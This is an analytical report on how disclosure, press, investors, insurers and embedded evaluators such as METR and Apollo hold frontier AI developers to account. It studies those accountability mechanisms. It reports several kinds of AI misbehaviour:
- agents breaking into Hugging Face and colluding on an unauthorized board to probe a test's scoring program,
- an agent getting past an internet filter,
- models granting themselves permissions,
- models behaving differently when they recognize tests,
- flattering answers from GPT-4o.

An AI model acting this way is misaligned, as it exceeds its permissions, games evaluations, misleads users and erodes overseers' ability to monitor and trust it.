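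This effect would be hard to observe, because a problem that nobody investigated leaves no record. Anthropic searched 133 million exchanges and published what it found, but it had no legal duty to do so, so the case doesn't test the objection. The danger is real enough to affect how legislators should write a disclosure rule. They can require the investigation itself, so that failing to investigate is a violation. They can also treat companies that report their own failures more leniently than those that get caught. In the example, if leniency cut the cost of publishing to $4 million, the expected saving would be $1.2 million and the team would investigate again. For written records, a rule can require specific facts, such as the tests a developer ran and their results, and leave internal discussion private.

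The third objection is that some details would help attackers or rivals. In a 2026 report, Anthropic says text may be removed from the public version because it might make misuse easier, or because its commercial sensitivity might outweigh the public benefit of publishing it. The second reason deserves less trust. The public and the company both want to keep weapons recipes secret, but when the secret is commercial, the company is weighing its own losses against other people's benefit.

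Sometimes both grounds apply to the same passage. After METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before, Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that revealing them would also show others how to go faster. The second reason is serious in a close race, but acting on it also protects Anthropic's lead.

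Anthropic has sometimes let outsiders judge its redactions. It showed METR everything it had removed from its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. In the 2026 report, Anthropic promises the removed text only to "some external reviewers". Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of Anthropic's board, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, but thezvi notes that it didn't do so for the August edition. Companies could also label each redaction with the reason for it, so that readers could see how much text was removed for commercial reasons without learning what it said.

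Some information needs to stay secret only for a short time. If Anthropic had announced in 2025 that its contractors could use its models without weapons filters, attackers would have learned that they could seek contractor jobs to get unfiltered access. By August 2026 the filters were running, so the announcement was much safer. In such cases, a company can warn the authorities as soon as it discovers the gap and tell the public once it has closed it.

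## How the press, customers and investors respond to what is disclosed

A company that changes its conduct after bad publicity might have made the same change anyway. The best way to find out is to compare it with a similar company that received no such publicity. There are almost no such comparisons in frontier AI, because there are few leading developers and the press covers all of them. An older kind of AI product allows a closer comparison.

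### Face analysis before and after an audit

In February 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They named three suppliers, IBM, Microsoft and Face++, whose products made few mistakes with lighter-skinned men and many with darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a second round of tests, from August 2018, of the same three suppliers plus Amazon and Kairos.

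| Supplier | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions of their products within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, were making about as many mistakes in August 2018 as the other three had made in the first audit. If the whole industry had been improving at the same rate for reasons unrelated to the audit, Amazon's and Kairos's products should have made fewer mistakes.

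This is good evidence, but Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos only once, so nobody knows how bad those products were before. They may have started out much worse and improved as quickly as the named companies' products. The comparison also involves only five companies. If being named made no difference and the ranking were random, the three named companies would still take the top three places one time in ten. Testing more photographs would make each error rate more precise but wouldn't reduce that chance. Both rounds also used the same photographs of members of parliament, so a supplier could have tuned its product to faces like those.

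Even so, three large improvements soon after the same audit are unlikely to be a coincidence. The audit probably brought them forward, even if the companies would have made them eventually. Conditions were unusually favorable, because buyers could compare products by a simple error rate, which suppliers could lower by training on more varied photographs. When the second audit named Amazon, the company instead disputed the audit's methods. Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so the audit was at most one cause among several.

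### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people excessively, praising terrible business ideas and congratulating a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. Users posted examples, reporters wrote about them, and within three days OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI would probably have acted without the press, because it monitors its products and users can complain to it directly. But OpenAI later said that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's manner was slightly off. It released the model anyway, because it had no test for flattery and trial users liked the new version. The public reaction then led OpenAI to act, and it promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block future releases.

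The correction cost OpenAI little, though, because it still had the old version and lost few if any sales by withdrawing the new one. Customers can also easily notice flattery, because it appears on their own screens, but no customer could have noticed that Anthropic's weapons filters were off on its contractors' platforms.

Customers can also push in the other direction. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many users complained that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. Many of those who complained missed GPT-4o's warmth, which was close to the trait that critics had found dangerous in April.

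### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. Former employees and charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owns a rival, was already suing the company. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, saying it had listened to civic leaders and held discussions with both attorneys general. It completed the revised restructuring that October, after the attorneys general had obtained commitments on safety and governance.

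Much more money was at stake than in the GPT-4o case, because investors had made part of a $40 billion funding round conditional on a restructuring by the end of 2025. But public criticism was backed by legal power, which is unusual. Attorneys general supervise charities' assets and can go to court to protect them, so OpenAI would have had to satisfy these two even if no newspaper had covered the plan. Delaware's attorney general had begun her review in 2024, before the largest public campaign. The critics supplied legal arguments and made the original plan politically harder to approve, which may have improved the terms.

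OpenAI also gave up only part of what it wanted. The revised structure still removed the cap on investors' profits.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the two largest independent AI developers paused some of their work, for overlapping reasons.

| Decision | Preceding problem | How outsiders learned of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run until August 28 | The July break-in, and doubts about how well it could control its new model, Astra | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 |
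| Anthropic halts outside cybersecurity tests and pauses riskier training for several weeks | Its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30 |
| OpenAI stops one training run, then pauses other work with its most capable models | An agent got past an internet filter on September 20 | OpenAI reported it some days later |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on September 28 |

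A developer would have had reason to stop even if the incidents had remained secret, because an agent that escapes from a test can damage the developer's own systems or expose it to a lawsuit. OpenAI stopped the affected run in September, before the public had heard of the problem, so publicity about it can't have been the cause.

Security needs account for another part of the August delay. OpenAI said on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyberattack capability in its safety framework. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the stronger controls it put in place before releasing the model. Such controls take time to build, regardless of press coverage.

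The influence of regulators is harder to assess. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, was already investigating the industry. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has received an investigative demand from the FTC. A Senate investigation of OpenAI began only in September, too late to explain the August pauses. Both investigations gave the companies reason to fear another incident, but OpenAI and Anthropic presented the pauses as their own decisions.

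Publicity seems most likely to have affected the scope of the September pause. After stopping the faulty run, OpenAI also paused other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, hours after disclosing that its agents had probed American government websites. The Associated Press tied the wider pause to those probes, while the Press Trust of India tied it to the agent that got past the filter. A developer that no longer trusts its containment would have good reason to stop everything even without publicity, so the timing doesn't show which concern mattered more.

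The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a decision made before exposure. Outsiders hadn't seen the model's test results, so they couldn't have criticized them. But the summer's coverage had shown OpenAI's managers how much another failure might hurt the company, which could have raised their estimates of both the chance of exposure and the penalty. Publicity about one model can deter a company from releasing the next. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because a model that ignores its limits is a poor product. The delay was fairly short, as outside testers have since run a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

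Customers did not visibly punish OpenAI when the break-in became public in the third quarter. thezvi judges that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter, and attributes this mainly to Anthropic models that users disliked and to how impressive Astra was. Anthropic had also disclosed breaches, so customers had no alternative with a clean record, but most seem to have chosen the model that did their work best.

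### What a company must tell investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus that includes its accounts, its important legal disputes and the main factors that make the investment risky. Information belongs in the prospectus if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC, the American securities regulator, reviews the prospectus but does not vouch for its accuracy, as the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states.

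Investors can enforce the rule themselves by suing a company whose prospectus contains a material falsehood or is misleading because it leaves out a fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, but they can recover no more than the offering price. Anthropic sold a record $81.3 billion of shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so its theoretical maximum liability is about 81,000 times a $1 million fine under an AI disclosure law. A real award would be far smaller, because investors recover only their losses and the company can subtract any fall in the share price that had another cause. The website The State of AI points out that talking about existential risk used to carry little risk for Anthropic and helped its brand, but the company is liable for what it writes in a prospectus.

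Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. Some of the risks are specific and unflattering. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* describes a September draft in which Anthropic conceded that its ability to assess models' safety is significantly limited because they may be aware of being tested. It also reported that models have been observed "granting themselves permissions they had not been given". Stating that this has already happened matters legally, because American courts have let investors sue companies that described a danger as hypothetical when it had already occurred.

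Other entries in Anthropic's prospectus present both too little safety and too much as financial risks for investors. Anthropic lists damage to Amodei's reputation as a risk, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It warns that an accident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. But it also warns that extra safety testing could weaken its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

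Every warning in the filing makes it harder for an investor to claim later that the company hid something, so the number of pages is a poor measure of candor. thezvi thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. The warnings do have a useful side effect, because investors who were told that Anthropic's precautions might slow it down would struggle to sue if it delayed a model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

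### The case for wider market disclosure

OpenAI has published no prospectus, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it has moved its expected share sale into the first half of 2027. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, object that a 2012 law lets such companies raise vast sums without public accounts. They want four changes:

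- Private companies would have to report publicly once they had raised enough money from enough people. Regulators would count the investors behind a pooled fund individually, so that a company couldn't stay under the threshold by grouping them.
- The SEC would define which AI incidents are material, including systemic model failures and significant changes to safety guardrails.
- Companies would report each such incident promptly, as they already must for serious cyberattacks, and describe their AI risk management every year.
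- The authorities would prosecute companies that make false claims about their AI.

This plan is attractive because auditors, banks, reporters and courts already know how to use company reports, and nobody would have to agree on which AI capabilities are dangerous. Strauss and O'Reilly think that AI's risks come from companies competing for markets and that stories about runaway superintelligence don't belong in corporate filings. Anthropic's prospectus, a year later, includes both kinds of risk. The Hugging Face break-in also makes the two harder to separate, because agents that left their test environment became a business problem within days.

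The proposed rule is weak because it covers only "material" information. If it had been in force while Anthropic's contractors could use its models without weapons filters, the company could reasonably have decided that investors didn't need to know, because no customer had left and no revenue was at risk. The second prospectus that Chakravorti wants for the public would address this gap, but securities law gives people who never bought shares no right to sue over what the document left out.

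### What Anthropic's investors did

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had set eight days earlier, and sold about 980 million of them instead of the planned 825 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day, up 17%, while American share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

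The 93 pages of warnings didn't deter investors, but they may have lowered the price. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion counting shares promised to staff, less than the $2 trillion under discussion in early October. A weak stock market could explain that gap equally well. OpenAI recently cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it expected, but nothing in EconoTimes' account connects this to OpenAI's safety record.

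The main objection to relying on investors is that they bear only part of the harm a company might cause. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, for an expected harm of $10 billion a year. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so if it is worth $1.5 trillion, their expected loss is at most $1.5 billion a year, and less if victims can't win in court. Investors' financial incentive to prevent harm disappears for the very worst outcome, and thezvi notes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

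Investors may welcome news that alarms other people. In November, shortly before the share sale, the outside evaluator METR reported that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration" in its AI development, according to the news site KSL. Someone worried about losing control of AI would see that as a warning, but a shareholder may take it to mean that better products will arrive sooner. Some large investors also gain from faster AI development because they make or design AI chips. AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC took part in a $26 billion private purchase of Anthropic shares alongside the public sale.

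Unhappy shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they can sell, which would lower the value of employees' shares and make it more expensive to raise money. Anthropic has enough cash that it won't need to raise more soon, but The Tech Portal puts its purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion. If its revenue falls short, it will have to ask investors for more money, and they will have much more influence than they do now.

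### What insurers could do

Insurers have a better reason than shareholders to care about harm to people outside a company, because they pay when their client has to compensate someone. An insurer can also ask for information before it agrees to cover a company, and charge more if the answers are bad. The premium would then reflect what the insurer learned, even if the public never saw that information.

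Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $500 million of damage, and puts the chance of a full claim at 1% a year if the developer is careful and 2% if it isn't. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the careful developer pays $5 million a year and the careless one $10 million. Saving $5 million will hardly persuade a developer to give up $200 million in sales by testing for longer. With $20 billion of cover, the saving would be $200 million, which is enough to matter. But Anthropic, quoted by CBS News, warns that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe.

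Insurers also need to know which developers are careful, but they usually learn this from past claims, and AI has few. So far, they have responded by preparing to exclude AI from coverage. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Few insurers use these exclusions yet, so many ordinary policies still implicitly cover AI accidents. Some new policies designed for AI cover only a specified model used for a declared purpose. Others exclude systems whose behavior the customer can't explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

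When an insurer excludes a risk, the developer has more reason to avoid an accident because it must bear the losses itself, at least until they exceed what it owns. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. Those promises put more of the cost of failure back on the developer. But an exclusion also removes a source of outside scrutiny, because an insurer has no reason to measure a risk it doesn't cover.

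The history of cyber insurance offers some hope that this will change. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* describes how insurers first covered cyberattacks by accident under older policies, then excluded them, and finally built a separate market. AI insurance seems to be going the same way. As claims accumulate, insurers could learn to price common accidents, such as an agent making unauthorized payments, but they can't learn to price a catastrophe this way because it may happen only once.

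### When pressure rewards appearances

Public attention may also lead companies to focus their safety work on whatever embarrasses them most. Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff, 60 of whom study rare but catastrophic failures. After a scandal over rude or flattering answers, it moves 30 of those 60 to work on the model's manner. Its safety budget is unchanged and its critics are happier, but half as many people now work on preventing a catastrophe. Total safety spending could also fall if managers come to see safety researchers mainly as a source of damaging headlines.

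Pressure can also fall on the wrong company. Reporters can write about Anthropic's missing filters because Anthropic published the facts, while a rival that has the same problem but published nothing escapes coverage. If customers move from a developer that admitted a failure to one that hid it, they reward concealment and fund the less careful company. A careful company may look secretive, too, if it guards its methods closely to prevent theft.

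How often this happens is unknown because companies rarely publish how they divide their safety budgets. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added tests for flattery, which can harm a user in a mental health crisis. This suggests that embarrassment doesn't always lead to cosmetic work. In the face-analysis audit, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the same test on every product they examined, so no supplier could look better by disclosing less.

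## What outside evaluators can see and what they have found

Customers, reporters and investors can respond only to what they know, and some facts about AI models are too useful to attackers or rivals to publish. One solution is to let a few outsiders examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions, much as an auditor examines a company's books and gives investors an opinion.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed plan for outside evaluation in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that publication alone isn't enough because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Readers also can't tell whether a company softened or left out a bad result in its own report. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which do this kind of evaluation and would benefit from more of it. Even so, evaluators'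 access clearly had room to improve, since at the end of 2025 most had no more access than an ordinary user.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

An auditor's conclusion is of little use unless readers know how much the auditor saw, so Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude | When feasible |
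|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system for a few weeks or months, with its safety filters on and off, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself | Standard tests revealed no glaring problem | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several systems for months, with samples of training logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and staff interviews | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Early to mid-2026 |
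| AAL-3, high | Every model and any decision, for years, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and nobody has tampered with it | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this plus tamper-evident records, the computing hardware and surprise inspections | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it wants to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

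Suppose a company says it spent two weeks testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon, and found no sign that it could. At AAL-1, auditors run some tests of their own but mostly accept the company's account. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests and compare the results with its logs. At AAL-3, they watch the testing as it happens and can ask about any other model. At AAL-4, they could also detect a second copy of the model that the company had secretly trained without safeguards.

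Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet because they need better tools, such as reliable ways to prove what a company's chips have computed. The dates in the table assume that somebody pays to develop these tools soon. Money is a smaller obstacle at the lower levels. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, which is little for a company with billions of dollars in quarterly sales.

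AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch deliberate fraud. They may be enough for a developer that cuts corners without hiding it. But heavier penalties give a dishonest developer more reason to hide violations, so a law that combined large fines with AAL-2 audits could encourage concealment that the audits are unlikely to catch.

### Why testing the finished model isn't enough

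Developers have usually given outside testers a finished model shortly before release. Even if the testers describe that model accurately, readers may get a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error.

An evaluator who tested only the product on sale would not have discovered that Anthropic's weapons filters were missing from contractors' platforms. Someone who stole the model's files could also run it without any of the filters the evaluator had tested.

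Tests before release also come too late for models a company already uses internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and that its staff were already using the most capable one in their work. A rule requiring outside tests only before release would not have covered any of these models.

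Training records contain evidence that evaluators may not find by testing the finished model. A model that behaves well in every test may be trustworthy, or it may have learned to behave well when somebody is watching. Evaluators are more likely to be able to tell which is true if they have copies of the model from different stages of training and know what behavior the company rewarded.

Deeper access also creates a security risk, because evaluators can lose the secrets they are shown. In August, METR's *Updates* described two security incidents in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises.

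### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has tested the leading companies' models for years. In October 2026, six of its staff received office space at Anthropic, company hardware, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's employees may share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

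Outside evaluators can't see Anthropic's customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will generally try to share such details when the need is great enough. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories.

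Other organizations have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic is in the early stages of working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and is also talking to Hugging Face.

METR's arrangement is close to what Amodei promised in September. It seems to fit AAL-2 best, because at AAL-3 the evaluators could examine any system or decision, including the architecture. The main weakness is the size of the team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that evaluators with the same access as employees also get the same volume of documents. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up, whereas large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Krell would still rather have the arrangement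 than not, and thinks the test is whether the team grows as the models become more capable.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, and thezvi describes the terms. METR's part concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

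| Evaluator | What it examines | Size and duration |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run at first, with a test of OpenAI's monitoring under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 |
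| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | A pilot, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has the most clearly defined task. It will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether difficult tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing unreleased models, copies from different stages of training, training data and records of behavior that its monitors flagged. Researchers will also be available to explain the material. Someone testing only the finished model could not properly answer most of these questions.

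OpenAI says that assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. It developed the rules with the assessors' input, and says it wants to balance deep access with security and confidentiality while preserving their independence. It adds that this kind of work is not yet standardized. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that leading AI companies signed in September.

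Critics reply that Altman promised more. According to thezvi, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and may talk only to certain people. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that outside auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access during his last week.

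The critics are right that the pilot falls short of the pledge. A narrow assignment does let six people examine four claims much more thoroughly than they could examine a whole company. But OpenAI has to agree to each assignment, so it can steer evaluators away from its weakest areas. The most important omission is the check on whether OpenAI follows its own rules, because rivals would need that information before they could trust OpenAI to be careful.

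### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI didn't learn until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. It then let outsiders investigate. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on August 26, the same day OpenAI released its own technical report. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, also took part in the outside scrutiny.

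METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

A developer could test agents one at a time, judge each harmless, and learn nothing about what 1,200 of them would do together. If METR is right about the motive, hiding the answers more carefully wouldn't have removed the agents' reason to attack.

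The motive is less certain than the message counts because investigators have to infer it from what the agents wrote and did, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what drove it. The investigation was also brief, as its title states, and covered a single incident. Future investigations may be harder. In October, METR warned that AI systems could start covering up evidence of their misbehavior, so developers should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as other critical security systems.

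It is hard to say how much the public would have learned without METR, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack first and OpenAI published its own account on the same day as METR. METR's clearest contribution was to give outsiders a description of the agents' conduct that didn't come from the company responsible for them.

OpenAI announced its two-week training pause on August 18, before the report came out, so publication can't have caused the pause. Two days after the report came out, OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run. The company may have learned of the findings earlier and acted on them, but the dates give no evidence that it changed anything after publication. In September, another of its agents got past an internet filter.

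OpenAI let one METR employee and one Redwood employee spend three weeks attacking the system it uses to monitor its agents internally. METR reported in October that the two had found several new vulnerabilities. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony on the Hugging Face incident to the US Senate. METR had asked for an analysis of internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as an example, but its November assignment at OpenAI doesn't include that analysis.

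### The pace of development at Anthropic

METR also investigated how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much AI contributed to that improvement. Anthropic treats this as a safety question because faster progress leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains.

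METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5, using evidence it collected between August 12 and October 29 in a project separate from its embedded team. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't test those models themselves.

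| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's combined benchmark index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would make about 23 months of progress in a year. According to METR, the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier progress looks slower than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Not everyone on METR's team agreed with the overall judgement. But thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so there is little reason to think it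 was looking for an alarming answer.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger gain in their own productivity, about 12 times on average with the most capable internal model. METR treated this as very loose evidence, partly because it came from informal polls on Slack. The figure also measures staff productivity rather than the speed of the whole research process. If an experiment takes one day to write and nine days to run, writing it 12 times faster shortens the process from ten days to just over nine, a gain of about 10%.

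METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If the pace of progress doubled, that would mean Anthropic would have been only about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR was much less sure of this figure, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on one. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and an evaluator with less access might have settled on one of the earlier answers.

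### What Anthropic told the public

METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

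Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But a reader told only "not yet" couldn't have known how close Anthropic was to its own threshold. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration and that saying "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then.

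No outsider without the private report could have found this discrepancy, and METR told the public something that Anthropic hadn't. METR submitted about 100 pages, but much of its evidence remains secret because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR could say which conclusions depended on the missing material, but readers still have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

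Deeper access may produce a report that outsiders find harder to check. Anthropic redacted nothing from the narrower review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it could have vetoed the whole text. The acceleration team saw far more confidential information and had to leave most of it out of its report. Congress could still subpoena the full report, as thezvi recommends, which would give the evidence to people with legal power.

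Anthropic has so far responded mainly by promising more information. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of the pace of its progress and take new steps on safety and security. The company wrote in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic also delayed its next training run, but Amodei had called for slower progress before METR finished.

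Earlier criticism may have had a larger effect on the evidence Anthropic provides. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and questions that weren't detailed enough. By August, Anthropic was giving METR internal data that went far beyond any survey. That looks like a response to the criticism, although McCandlish says Anthropic began the project because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

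### What tests can't establish

Even an evaluator with complete access can run only a limited number of tests and must infer from them what a model might do later. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 test conversations, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. In a product that handles ten million conversations a day, a rate just below 0.1% would still mean almost 10,000 dangerous answers daily.

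The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. They rarely are, because attackers look for requests that nobody has tried, and customers connect models to tools that the evaluator never saw. Benchmark success generalizes poorly for the same reason. METR limited its estimate for Anthropic to "well-specified tasks", which a computer or an expert can grade, and it is still unclear how much faster the models are improving at open-ended work.

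Audit results can also go out of date, because developers change filters, instructions and tools after an audit, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, so that it expires automatically when those conditions change.

Some models recognize that they are being tested. LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, showed signs of this in about 13% of automated test scenarios. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary cases but never when it recognizes a test. Evaluators will measure a rate of about 1.7% if it recognizes 13% of tests, but only 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate, if it recognizes 90%. Models can also recognize a test without showing any sign of it, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have recognized more than 13% of its tests.

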